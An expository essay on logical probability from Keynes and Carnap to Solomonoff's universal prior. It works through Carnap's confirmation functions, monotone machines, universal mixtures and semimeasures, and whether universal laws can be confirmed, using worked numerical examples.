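# The universal prior as a successor to logical probability, and its dependence on a reference machine

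## Logical probability and the objections to it

Logical probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Its defenders maintain that this degree is fixed by logic alone, not by personal opinion or observed frequency, just as logic settles whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the idea its classic statement in 1921, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked from 1942 until his death in 1970 to turn it into a calculus. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff pursued the same aim by a different method. His universal prior assigns probabilities to strings of data according to the lengths of the computer programs that produce them, with more probability going to strings that a short program can produce. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the universal prior depends on the choice of a reference machine. It is hard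 to judge whether a probability with this dependence still counts as logical without knowing what Keynes and Carnap wanted and where their attempts ran into trouble.

### Priors and updating

A probability assignment gives every statement a number between 0 and 1. Logical truths receive 1, contradictions receive 0, and if two statements exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The conditional probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e, written P(h | e), is P(h and e) divided by P(e). Bayes's theorem follows directly:

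P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h), the prior, is the probability of h before any data come in, and P(e | h), the likelihood, measures how strongly one would expect e if h were true. A person who learns only e and then adopts P(h | e) as the new probability of h updates by conditionalisation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives the example of a factory where three engines produce 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% respectively are faulty. An inspector picks up a faulty item and asks which engine made it. The priors are the engines' shares of production, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the overall probability that an item is faulty is 1/30. By Bayes's theorem, the fault raises the first engine's probability to 0.2, lowers the second's to 0.2 and raises the third's to 0.6.

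In this example the priors come from production figures. A scientist who compares two theories of gravitation has no such figures, because there is no set of observed universes in which to count how often each theory holds. The axioms constrain the step from prior to posterior but leave the prior open, so two people with different priors can reason without error from the same data and still disagree. Logical probability was a proposal to supply priors that every reasoner would have to accept.

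### Keynes's relation and Ramsey's doubt

*A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) treats probability as a property of arguments. A proposition is probable only relative to a body of knowledge, just as a place is distant only relative to a starting point. What a person knows is subjective, but once that knowledge is given, the degree of belief it justifies is "fixed objectively, and is independent of our opinion". New evidence gives the hypothesis a new probability relative to the enlarged evidence, but it does not refute the earlier probability, which still holds relative to the original evidence.

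Keynes extended deductive entailment to include partial entailment, and took probability to measure its degree. For example, "p and q" entails p, but p alone only partly entails "p and q". Two features of his account caused difficulty later. First, he thought the relation could not be defined in simpler terms and that a reasoner has to recognise it directly. Second, many of his probabilities have no numerical value, and some cannot be compared with each other. If the barometer is high and the clouds are black, Keynes saw no reason to suppose that rain must be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely. He allowed numerical values only where a problem reduces to a finite set of equally probable alternatives. To establish that the alternatives are equally probable, he relied on the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives have the same probability when no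 known reason favours one over another.

Keynes also saw that repeated observation cannot raise the probability of a generalisation whose initial probability is zero. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered this problem with a principle of limited variety, which holds that the characteristics of objects, however numerous, occur together in a finite number of groups. If so, two sets of qualities found together have some nonzero probability of belonging to the same group, and further observation can raise it. But limited variety is a hypothesis about nature, and a universe without it involves no contradiction, so a theory that needs the principle does not rest on logic alone.

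Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, questioned whether Keynes's probability relations exist. Keynes held that such a relation connects any two propositions that are free of self-contradiction. In his review of the *Treatise*, Ramsey (1922) considered two unconnected propositions, "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Assigning the value 1/2 in such cases leads to contradictions, so Keynes would have concluded that the relation has no numerical value. Ramsey found it more natural to conclude that there is no relation. Four years later, in "Truth and Probability", he wrote of these relations in general, "I do not perceive them", and said he would need an argument to believe in them. He observed that even for the simplest pairs, such as "This is red" and "That is red", nobody claims to be sure what the relation is.

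In the same essay, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey then proposed a subjective theory, in which probabilities are the degrees of belief of actual people. A subjective theory requires a person's degrees of belief to be consistent with one another, but otherwise leaves the choice of prior to that person. It is the fallback if the logical programme fails, which is why so much depended on whether somebody could produce the missing argument.

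### Carnap's smallest case

Carnap answered by defining the probability relation instead of relying on people to perceive it. *On Inductive Logic* (1945) sketched a system that he later developed in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He first separated two concepts that he thought earlier writers had confused: the long-run relative frequency of a property, which is a matter of empirical fact, and the degree of confirmation c(h, e), which is a relation between two sentences. Inductive logic deals only with the degree of confirmation.

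The construction begins with a simple formal language, containing names for individuals (a, b and so on) and predicates for their properties (F, G and so on). A state description says of every individual whether or not it has each property, and so describes one complete way the world might be, as far as the language can express it. Carnap gives every state description a positive weight, m, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weight of any other sentence is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true, and the degree of confirmation is

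c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e).

If e entails h, then c(h, e) = 1. If c(h, e) = 3/4, then three quarters of the weight of e lies on states where h is also true. This gives Keynes's partial entailment an exact meaning, but only after someone has chosen the weights. Carnap noted that the axioms alone determine c only in special cases where its value is 0 or 1, and he called a theory that stops there quite useless for application.

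The smallest case in which an observer could learn from experience has one predicate, F, and two individuals, a and b. The observer finds that a is F and asks how probable it is that b is F. There are four state descriptions and two obvious ways to distribute weight among them.

| State description | Equal weight on state descriptions | Equal weight on structure descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fa and Fb | 1/4 | 1/3 |
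| Fa and not Fb | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| not Fa and Fb | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| not Fa and not Fb | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If the four state descriptions have equal weight, Fa has weight 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and "Fa and Fb" has weight 1/4, so c(Fb, Fa) = (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. Fb also had weight 1/2 before any observation, so observing that a is F does not change how strongly the observer should expect b to be F.

A larger sample does not change the prediction. Carnap considered a language with 101 individuals, in which an observer has found the first hundred to be F. Only two state descriptions fit this evidence, one in which the last individual is F and one in which it is not. They have equal weight, so the probability that the last individual is F is still 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if fifty of the hundred had been F, or none. Carnap rejected this measure because anyone who used it would never learn from experience. He thought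 Ludwig Wittgenstein had it in mind when defining probability in the *Tractatus*.

The right-hand column of the table starts from structure descriptions. A structure description specifies how many individuals have each property, but not which ones. The example has three: both individuals are F, exactly one is F, or neither is F. Each receives weight 1/3, and the middle one's 1/3 is split equally between the two state descriptions that realise it. Fa then has weight 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as before, but "Fa and Fb" has weight 1/3, so c(Fb, Fa) = 2/3. One favourable case has therefore raised the expectation from 1/2 to 2/3. Carnap called the resulting function c*. After a hundred favourable cases out of a hundred, it gives a probability of 101/102 that the next case will be favourable.

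All of this learning comes from the way c* distributes the initial weight. With four individuals there are sixteen state descriptions and five structure descriptions. The state in which all four individuals are F is the only one in its structure, so it receives 1/5. A state in which two are F and two are not shares its structure with five others, so it receives 1/30. A uniform state therefore starts with six times the weight of any one evenly mixed state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap offered this as a replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform, making the preference for uniformity part of the definition of confirmation and therefore not a claim about the world.

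Carnap divided the justification for that definition into two parts. The first is symmetry, the requirement that m stay the same when the names of individuals are swapped. He thought there were compelling reasons for it, because deductive logic does not distinguish between individuals either. Symmetry alone does not produce learning, since the equal-weight measure in the left-hand column is symmetrical too. Learning comes from the second part, which gives structures equal weight. Carnap conceded that the principle of indifference could not support this step, because structure descriptions, unlike individuals, differ conspicuously in their logical features. He wrote that only the consequences of c* could justify choosing it. That is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it means that the theory relies on a prior judgement about which inductions are good, when it was supposed to provide such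 judgements.

### The continuum of inductive methods

With more predicates, c* has a general formula. A language with p predicates distinguishes k = 2^p fully specific kinds of individual, one for each way of affirming or denying all the predicates. The width w of a property is the number of these kinds that it covers. If s individuals have turned up so far and s₁ of them had the property, then c* gives the next individual the property with probability

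(s₁ + w) / (s + k).

With F as the only predicate, w = 1 and k = 2, and one favourable case gives 2/3 again. If the language also contains a predicate G, about which nobody has observed anything, F covers two kinds out of four, and the same evidence gives (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 3/5. With ten predicates the value is 513/1025, barely above 1/2. How much one observed F raises the probability of another therefore depends on the vocabulary the language has for describing other matters.

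In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap embedded c* in a family of measures that differ in a single number, λ (lambda). In the notation used here, the formula that Kaneko, in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, takes from that book reads

(s₁ + λ × w/k) / (s + λ).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency s₁/s and the relative width w/k, which depends only on the language. The parameter λ is the number of observations that the relative width counts for. Setting λ = k gives back c*. The table shows the case of one predicate, for which w/k = 1/2, when every individual observed so far has been F.

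| λ | Next is F, after 1 of 1 | Next is F, after 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 (this is c*) | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both extremes of λ are unattractive. At λ = 0 the prediction equals the observed frequency, so a single observed F makes the next one certain, and the mixed state descriptions have no weight. An infinite λ gives back the measure under which observations never change the prediction. For every value in between, the prediction approaches the observed frequency as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on λ. If λ stays fixed while the language gains predicates, the problem with G also disappears, because F still covers half of the kinds. However, the structure of the language does not determine the value of λ.

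Carnap first treated the choice of the number as a practical one. In 1952 he wrote that an inductive method is an instrument for forming expectations, and that a person may exchange it, as he would "a saw or an automobile", for one that serves him better. He had already pointed out in 1950 that for any two methods there are possible worlds in which the first does better than the second. But a method's record is a reason to keep using it only if past success is evidence of future success, and judging how strong that evidence is requires an inductive method.

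Carnap later moved away from this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1963 he still allowed experience to influence the choice, but ranked it below a principled choice that follows from a prior decision about the theoretical framework, meaning the language together with its rules. If a framework determines one measure, a statement of the form "c(h, e) = r" is true or false by virtue of the framework, just as a theorem of deductive logic is. The choice of framework then needs a justification. His last papers on the subject, which appeared in 1971 and 1980, enlarged the class of admissible measures by introducing further parameters, for instance for how similar two colours are. He had come closer to the subjective theory, which accepts any coherent prior, though he never gave up symmetry.

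### Five objections

By the middle of the 1960s critics had put five objections to the programme, and anyone who revives its aim has to meet them.

1. Nothing in logic singles out one measure. Ramsey could not perceive the relations to which Keynes appealed, and Carnap, who defined them instead, ended with a continuum of definitions and no logical ground for preferring one of them.

2. The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides the cases. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a book of unknown colour is red with probability 1/2 if the cases are "red" and "not red", but the same reasoning gives 1/2 to green and 1/2 to blue, and the three together exceed 1.

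3. Degrees of support depend on the language in which one states the evidence. Nelson Goodman (1955) showed that the same observations support opposite predictions if one trades "green" for an artificial predicate such as his "grue". Carnap's reply, that the choice of predicates is a practical question about frameworks, accepts the dependence.

4. Universal laws about an infinite domain receive probability zero. Carnap himself proved that under c* every purely general sentence in the infinite language has an initial weight of either 0 or 1, which leaves a law such as "everything is F" beyond the reach of any finite amount of evidence.

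5. No computable confirmation function, meaning one whose values a mechanical procedure can work out, learns every computable pattern. Hilary Putnam (1963) proved that for each such function, c* included, there is a computable hypothesis which the function never comes to accept, even if every observation agrees with it.

The objections are not equally damaging. The second and third concern how the problem is described, and a Carnapian can accept them by relativising every degree of support to a language. The fourth is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that scientists confirm laws. Carnap responded to it by speaking of the confirmation of the next instance instead. Putnam's result is a theorem about a class of methods, and changing λ or the vocabulary does not avoid it as long as the function remains computable.

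### Sequences and machines

Solomonoff's approach starts from a plainer kind of evidence than Carnap's, a string of bits that records individuals in the order they turn up, with 1 for each that is F and 0 for each that is not. A confirmation function then predicts the next bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that little is lost by representing evidence this way, because other inductive tasks, including classification and curve fitting, can be rephrased as sequence prediction. Questions about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven are nearly in that form already. They say that only the predictions matter for making decisions, though this may not satisfy someone who wants to understand a law for its own sake.

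The order of the bits matters in such strings, but Carnap's measures don't depend on it. Most people would expect a 0 to follow 0101010101. Five of the ten bits are 1, so c* gives the next bit a probability of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/2 of being 1, as it would for 1111100000 or any other arrangement of five ones and five zeros. No value of λ does better, because of symmetry. The comparison is slightly unfair to Carnap, who required symmetry only where the names of individuals have the same logical standing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he made an exception for languages whose names mark positions in a series. But for those languages symmetry no longer helps to choose the weights, and one needs some other account of which patterns a reasoner should expect.

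The theory of computation supplies a very wide notion of pattern. A function is computable if a fixed, finite list of instructions leads from any input to the correct value in a finite number of steps, however large. Carnap likewise distinguished between what is computable in principle and what is feasible in practice. In his system, an effective procedure computes the weight under c* of any sentence without variables, but listing the state descriptions one by one is usually hopeless. For 101 individuals and one predicate, there are 2^101 of them, roughly 2.5 × 10^30. An infinite sequence of bits is computable if a finite list of instructions produces its bits one after another without end. The alternating sequence is computable, and so are the binary digits of π, although the digits of π look random to anyone who does not know their source.

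In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing gave "list of instructions" a precise meaning. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. A table of rules specifies, for each combination of state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. So far, every method of calculation that mathematicians have recognised as mechanical can be carried out by some Turing machine. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this will always be so. It cannot be proved, because "mechanical" is an informal notion, but hardly anyone doubts it.

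Each Turing machine carries out one task, but Turing showed that some machines can simulate any other. Such a universal machine reads a description of another machine from its tape, followed by that machine's input, and produces the output the other machine would have produced. An ordinary computer approximates a universal machine, with a finite memory in place of the endless tape. The description and the input together form a program, which is a string of bits with a definite length, so Solomonoff can rank patterns by how short their programs are.

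There are infinitely many universal machines, and they differ in how they encode the machines they imitate. A pattern with a very short program on one may need a long program on another. Rathmanner and Hutter regard Solomonoff's theory as arguably the solution to the problem of formalising optimal induction. In their table comparing inductive and deductive reasoning, Bayes's rule corresponds to the deductive rule of inference, and the prior corresponds to the non-logical axioms. Keynes and Carnap had hoped for a prior that belonged to logic.

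## How the universal prior is defined

Ray Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he was already interested in induction and discussed it with Carnap, who taught there. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, found four pages of technical notes from March 1951 in Carnap's papers, headed with Solomonoff's name. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, stated his problem in Carnap's notation. He wanted to find c(a, T), the degree of confirmation of the hypothesis that the continuation a comes next, given that a long sequence of symbols T has occurred.

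Solomonoff took ideas as well as notation from Carnap. Carnap required a reasoner to use all the available evidence, and Solomonoff's sequence has to contain everything that is to count in the induction. Carnap also argued that predictions do not need laws, and Solomonoff meant his methods to go straight from past data to particular future events. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, an undated manuscript, Solomonoff called his method "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap", with a more complex probability function. He thought Carnap's first function could deal only with the regularities of a Bernoulli sequence, in which each symbol has a fixed probability regardless of earlier symbols, while his own could deal with any describable regularity.

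Solomonoff rejected Carnap's way of arriving at the prior. In a 1997 memoir quoted by Sterkenburg, he complained that Carnap's probabilities depended heavily on the language used to describe the universe, and that the data had less and less influence on predictions as the language grew (as happens with c*). He believed that his own theory overcame both difficulties. Sterkenburg thinks this too optimistic, because the method starts from data already divided into distinct symbols. Someone must first decide, for example, whether a 1 records "green" or Goodman's "grue".

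The 1964 paper proposed four models of induction, but according to its abstract, "few rigorous results are presented". In one model, the prior of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made this idea rigorous around 1970. The definition used today is largely Levin's.

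### Monotone machines

Levin's version uses a monotone machine, a kind of Turing machine that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes as having an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. The machine reads its input from left to right without going back, and writes its output from left to right without erasing. If it needs another input bit and none has arrived, it pauses until one does. Extra input can therefore lengthen the output but never change what is already written.

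A monotone machine does not have to halt. A program that prints the binary digits of π runs forever, and it counts as a program for every initial segment of those digits. This suits prediction, where the task is to infer how a sequence continues from its beginning.

Now suppose that the input bits come from tosses of a fair coin. The universal prior of a string x, written M_U(x), is the probability that the universal machine U then prints an output beginning with x. The chance that the first tosses spell out a given program p of length ℓ(p) is 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

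M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for x. A program p is minimal for x if it makes U print an output beginning with x and no shorter initial part of p does so. Without this restriction the sum would count the same tosses again and again. If the one-bit program 0 already prints x, then so does every longer input that starts with 0, and those inputs contribute another 1/2 at each length, so the total would be infinite.

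To predict the next bit b after x, one conditions in the usual way:

M_U(b | x) = M_U(xb) / M_U(x).

The formula has the same form as Carnap's for the degree of confirmation. Carnap assigned initial weights directly to descriptions of the world, whereas here the initial weights are on programs, and a string's weight is the total weight of the programs that print it.

### A toy machine

A machine with only four kinds of program is enough to see the formula at work. It is monotone but not universal.

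| Program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 1/2 |
| 10 | 111111… | 1/4 |
| 110 | 010101… | 1/8 |
| 111, then any bits | a copy of those bits | 1/8 in total |

The minimal programs for the string 0 are 0, 110 and 1110, the last of which is the copy instruction followed by a 0. If we drop the subscript for this machine, M(0) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. The alternating program, 110, does not produce 00, and the copying program needs one more bit, so M(00) = 1/2 + 1/32 = 0.53125. For 000 the sum is 1/2 + 1/64 = 0.515625.

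After one zero, the probability of another is therefore 0.53125/0.6875, or about 0.77. After two, it is 0.515625/0.53125, or about 0.97. Carnap's c* gives 0.67 and 0.75. The toy machine learns faster because it starts with half its weight on a program that prints only zeros. After one zero, most of the uncertainty comes from the alternating program, which has 18% of the remaining weight. The second zero rules that program out, so the only uncertainty left comes from the copying program, which makes either bit equally likely.

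Unlike those of c*, the toy machine's predictions depend on the order of the digits. After 0101010101, c* gives a probability of 1/2 that the next digit is 0, while the toy machine gives about 0.9995. After 1111100000, the toy machine also gives 1/2, because only its copying program can print that string. For the same reason, it never learns the pattern 001001001…, however long the pattern continues.

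The prior's predictions depend on the table of programs. If programs 0 and 110 swap outputs, the alternating pattern has weight 1/2 and the unbroken run of zeros has only 1/8, so the probability of a second zero after the first falls from 0.77 to 0.23.

### Universal machines

A universal monotone machine U can simulate every monotone machine. Let V₁, V₂, V₃, … be a list of all monotone machines. Each Vᵢ has a code p(i), chosen so that no code is the beginning of another, which lets U detect where the code ends and the rest of the input starts. When U reads p(i) followed by input s, it prints what Vᵢ would print on s.

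The coin tosses have a probability of 2^(−ℓ(p(i))) of beginning with the code for Vᵢ. If they do, U prints x with the same probability as Vᵢ. Hence

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(p(i))) × M_V(x), with V = Vᵢ.

If the toy machine's code on U is 20 bits long, M_U gives every string at least 1/1,048,576 of the probability that the toy machine gives it. This fraction is the same however long the string is.

Young distinguishes weaker senses of "universal". One requires only that a machine can print any string when given the right input. A machine that copies its input meets this condition, but it gives a run of n zeros the probability 2^(−n), while a machine that prints zeros whatever its input gives the same run the probability 1. As n grows, 2^(−n) falls below every fixed fraction of 1. The toy machine can also print every string, but it gives the first n bits of 001001001… a probability of only 2^(−n−3).

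### A mixture of hypotheses

The second definition begins with hypotheses instead of programs. For example, a Bayesian might consider four hypotheses: the data are all zeros, all ones, alternating, or the tosses of a fair coin. If her priors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the probability she gives to 00 is 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 0.53125, the same as under the toy machine. Her probabilities for all other strings also match the machine's.

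The universal mixture extends her list to a vast class of hypotheses. Its members are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and both parts of that name need explaining. An ordinary probability measure gives x0 and x1 probabilities that add up to the probability of x. A semimeasure ν may give them less:

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), and the empty string receives at most 1.

A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some program can approximate each of its values from below, with estimates that may rise but never fall. M_U has this property. To estimate M_U(x), one runs more and more programs on U for longer and longer and records which of them have printed x. The estimate is the share of coin-toss sequences known so far to produce x, which never shrinks. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print x later, so there is no general way to tell how far the estimate is below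 the true value. Levin allowed all lower semicomputable semimeasures because a program can list them, which is impossible for the computable measures.

Let ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on be such a list, and give each member a positive weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The weights must themselves be open to approximation from below. The universal mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ × νᵢ(x).

One prior dominates another if it is at least a fixed positive fraction of it on every string. The mixture dominates every member of its list, because no term of the sum is negative:

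ξ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ × νⱼ(x) ≥ wᵢ × νᵢ(x).

Suppose that a predictor incurs a loss of −log₂ q whenever it gave probability q to the bit that then occurred. Its total loss on a string is −log₂ of the probability it gave the whole string. Since ξ gives every string at least wᵢ times the probability that νᵢ gives it, the total loss of ξ never exceeds that of νᵢ by more than log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, as Sterkenburg shows for mixtures generally. This bound holds for every individual string, whatever its length, and doesn't require the assumption that νᵢ or anything else on the list produced the data.

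In the toy case, the hypothesis "all zeros" has weight 1/2, so the total log loss on an endless run of zeros stays below one bit. Carnap's c* gives a run of n zeros the probability 1/(n + 1), so its total loss reaches ten bits after 1,023 zeros and keeps growing without bound. Because the loss is unbounded, c* does not dominate "all zeros", the simplest deterministic hypothesis.

However, the limit log₂(1/wᵢ) depends on the weight, and the definition requires only that the weight be positive. If the weight is 2^(−1,000,000), the guarantee still holds, but it allows a loss of a million bits, which is too large a limit to be useful to an observer with a short record.

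### The missing probability

The toy machine loses no probability, since each of its programs keeps printing as long as input arrives. Suppose instead that program 10 prints a single 1 and then stops printing. M(1) is still 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.3125, but only the copying program can continue the string, so M(10) and M(11) are each 0.03125. After a first 1, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.8 there is no next bit.

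Every universal machine has such leaks because it imitates every other machine, including those that stop printing. Some of these halt, and others run forever without printing another bit. One cannot fix this by first removing the programs that stop printing, because no general procedure can identify them.

Solomonoff's remedy was to normalise, which means to divide the available probability between the two possible next bits in proportion:

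M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the example both bits now have probability 1/2. Normalisation never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds. It keeps the odds of 0 against 1 as the next bit at each step, but it can change the odds between longer strings. Before normalisation, the modified machine makes 00 seventeen times as probable as 10 (0.53125 against 0.03125). Afterwards 10 has probability 0.15625 and 00 is only 3.4 times as probable, because normalisation gives the weight of the program that stopped to longer strings that begin with its output.

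Another drawback of normalising is that the prior is no longer lower semicomputable. As a computation proceeds, the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator can rise, so the estimate of their quotient can rise or fall. The normalised prior is only limit-computable, meaning that a program's estimates eventually converge to the right value. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts this would not simply use a mixture of all limit-computable measures, which would lose no probability to begin with.

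The alternative is to keep the leak and give it a meaning, which is mathematically straightforward. Sterkenburg notes that a semimeasure can be treated as an ordinary probability measure on a larger set of outcomes, which includes finite sequences as well as infinite ones. The 0.8 in the example is then the probability that the sequence is a single 1 and ends there. If the sequence records the history of the universe, the leak is the probability that the universe ends. If it records an agent's perceptions, the leak is the probability that they cease, which can be read as the agent's death. Sterkenburg mentions Martin and colleagues (2016) and Wyeth and Hutter (2026) among those who have tried to interpret semimeasures.

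He objects that interpreting the leak as an end of the universe fits badly with the claim that binary prediction covers every inductive problem. If the bits can encode everything, they can also encode the end of the world. Every second bit could record whether anything further will happen, and the predictor would then learn about endings as it learns about everything else. He thinks semimeasures are mainly a formal necessity, needed for the theory to have a universal prior within its own class. That seems right about their origin, though a device introduced for technical reasons can still have a useful interpretation. A harder problem for interpreting the leak as an ending or a death is that its size depends on the machine. In the example, changing program 10 raised the chance of an ending from 0 to 0.8, though nothing about the data or the world had changed.

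### Which definitions coincide

The program definition and the mixture definition pick out the same class of priors. Young reports that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) proved two results. The first is that the semimeasures monotone machines produce from coin tosses are exactly the lower semicomputable ones, ignoring the value at the empty string, which is always 1 for a machine. The second is that the priors M_U, for all universal machines U, are exactly the universal mixtures ξ.

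The easier half of the second proof shows that M_U is a universal mixture. The first coin tosses select a code p(i), with probability 2^(−ℓ(p(i))), and the remaining tosses are the input to Vᵢ. If U prints nothing on inputs that do not start with a code, M_U is the sum of the priors of all the machines Vᵢ, each with the weight 2^(−ℓ(p(i))). Since these machines produce every semimeasure in the class, the sum is a universal mixture. Wood and his co-authors included the condition on other inputs in their definition of a universal machine, but Young has since shown that it is unnecessary. The converse is harder to prove because the weights in a mixture need not be powers of 1/2. Sterkenburg states a more general version that also allows sources of random input other than a fair coin.

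Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing the weights of a mixture. A Bayesian who spreads her prior over every lower semicomputable hypothesis must make the same choice, even if she never mentions Turing machines. Ramsey's successors would recognise this as the ordinary choice of a prior, with the added restriction that every hypothesis in the class must have a prior probability above zero.

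However, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others without being universal mixtures. One example starts with a universal mixture ξ, halves its value on every string of two or more bits, and assigns exactly 1/2 to each of the strings 0 and 1. The new prior is at least half of ξ everywhere, so it dominates every semimeasure that ξ dominates. But it loses no probability before the first bit, whereas a universal mixture always loses some because one of its components belongs to a machine that never prints anything. In Young's terms, the machine corresponding to the new prior always prints a first bit, so it cannot imitate a machine that prints nothing.

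The difference matters little in practice, since it adds at most one bit to the total loss, but it affects the argument for the universal prior. The bound on total loss relied only on dominance. If such guarantees are the reason for adopting M_U, they are an equally good reason for adopting priors that no universal machine produces. Someone who wants to defend only the priors M_U needs a further argument, perhaps that a reasoner should give some weight to every hypothesis in the class, including the hypothesis that no data will ever arrive.

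Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the problem of choosing one. Young considers such averages, with a positive weight for every universal machine, as a model of learning from many separate sequences. He proves that every such average is itself a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture can be written as such an average. The first part is plausible because if each component of the average gives every hypothesis a positive weight, so does the average. By the result of Wood and his co-authors, some single universal machine then produces the same prior. The average also requires a weight for each machine, and those weights need justification as much as the choice of a single machine did.

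## Whether universal laws can be confirmed

Carnap's c* gives a run of n positive cases the probability 1/(n + 1). If a population has N members, the law that all of them are F amounts to a run of length N. Once n of them have turned out to be F, the probability of the law is therefore

(1/(N + 1)) / (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

Rathmanner and Hutter work this out for a population of a million ravens. After an observer has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, the law that all ravens are black has a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%. The observer should therefore be 99.9% sure that a non-black raven exists, while expecting the next one to be black with probability 1,001/1,002. The observer would have to inspect about half the population before the law reached even odds. Rathmanner and Hutter use the example against the philosopher Patrick Maher, who had argued in 2004 that assuming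 a finite population was enough to make laws confirmable. If the population is infinite, the law's probability is zero however many black ravens have been observed.

The next raven can be almost certain to be black even when the law that all ravens are black has probability zero. The law's probability is the product of the probabilities of its instances, each given all the earlier ones. This infinite product is above zero only if the probabilities of an exception at each step have a finite sum. Under c* they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Li (2014), in *Why Inductive Logic Needs Solomonoff Prior?*, proves that Carnap's other measures also give the law probability zero, for every λ above zero.

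A Carnapian can settle for a weaker claim, such as that at least 99% of ravens are black. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) starts from a uniform prior over the fraction of black ravens, which gives the same predictions as c*. After n black ravens, the hypothesis that the fraction is at least 1 − ε has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1). For ε = 1%, this probability passes 99% after 458 ravens. That may be enough for most practical purposes, but the law that all ravens are black still has probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

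### A program for the law

Let 1^n stand for a run of n ones, where each 1 records an individual that is F. On every universal machine, some finite program prints ones for ever. If its length is ℓ, M(1^n) is at least 2^(−ℓ) for every n. A longer run is never more probable than a shorter one, so M(1^n) falls towards a limit L that is also at least 2^(−ℓ). L is the prior probability of the law that every individual is F. After n ones, the probability that the run continues to length m is M(1^m)/M(1^n). As m grows, this tends to L/M(1^n), which is the law's probability after n ones. As n grows, M(1^n) falls to L, so the law's probability tends to 1.

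On the toy machine of the previous section, this gives "zeros for ever" a probability of 0.5/0.515625, or 0.97, after only three zeros.

This answers the objection, since the law now has a positive prior probability, which evidence can raise close to 1. But the argument uses only the fact that the program has finite length. Any prior that gives the law a positive probability L works equally well, because the probability of the run must then fall to L as the run gets longer.

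### Other priors that confirm laws

In 1921, more than forty years before Solomonoff's paper, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys argued that scientists' confidence in laws makes sense only if laws have positive prior probabilities. All the candidate laws can have positive priors if one can arrange them in a list, because infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite sum.

Hutter himself shows that a small change to the prior is enough. He puts half the prior on the hypothesis that every raven is black and spreads the other half evenly over all possible fractions of black ravens, from 0 to 1. After n black ravens, the law has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a hundred, this is 101/102, the same probability that c* gives to just the next raven being black. The probability that the next raven is not black drops from 1/(n + 2) under c* to 1/(n + 2)², and the sum of these smaller probabilities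 over all n is finite.

| Cases seen, all alike | Law under c*, population of a million | Law with half the prior on it | Law on the toy machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.000004 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.92 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | over 0.9999 |

In 1966 the logician Jaakko Hintikka built a similar repair into Carnap's own system. He first divided the weight among statements of which kinds of individual exist at all. With one predicate and an infinite population there are three: everything is F, nothing is F, or there are some of each. Suppose that each receives 1/3 and that c* governs the mixed case. After one or more positive cases and no negative ones, the law that everything is F has probability

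(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

exactly as with Hutter's prior. According to Li, the price is one of Carnap's axioms, under which the probability that the next individual is of a given kind depends only on the number of that kind seen so far and the size of the sample. Sandy Zabell (1997) confirmed laws by a simpler route, but he also had to modify this axiom.

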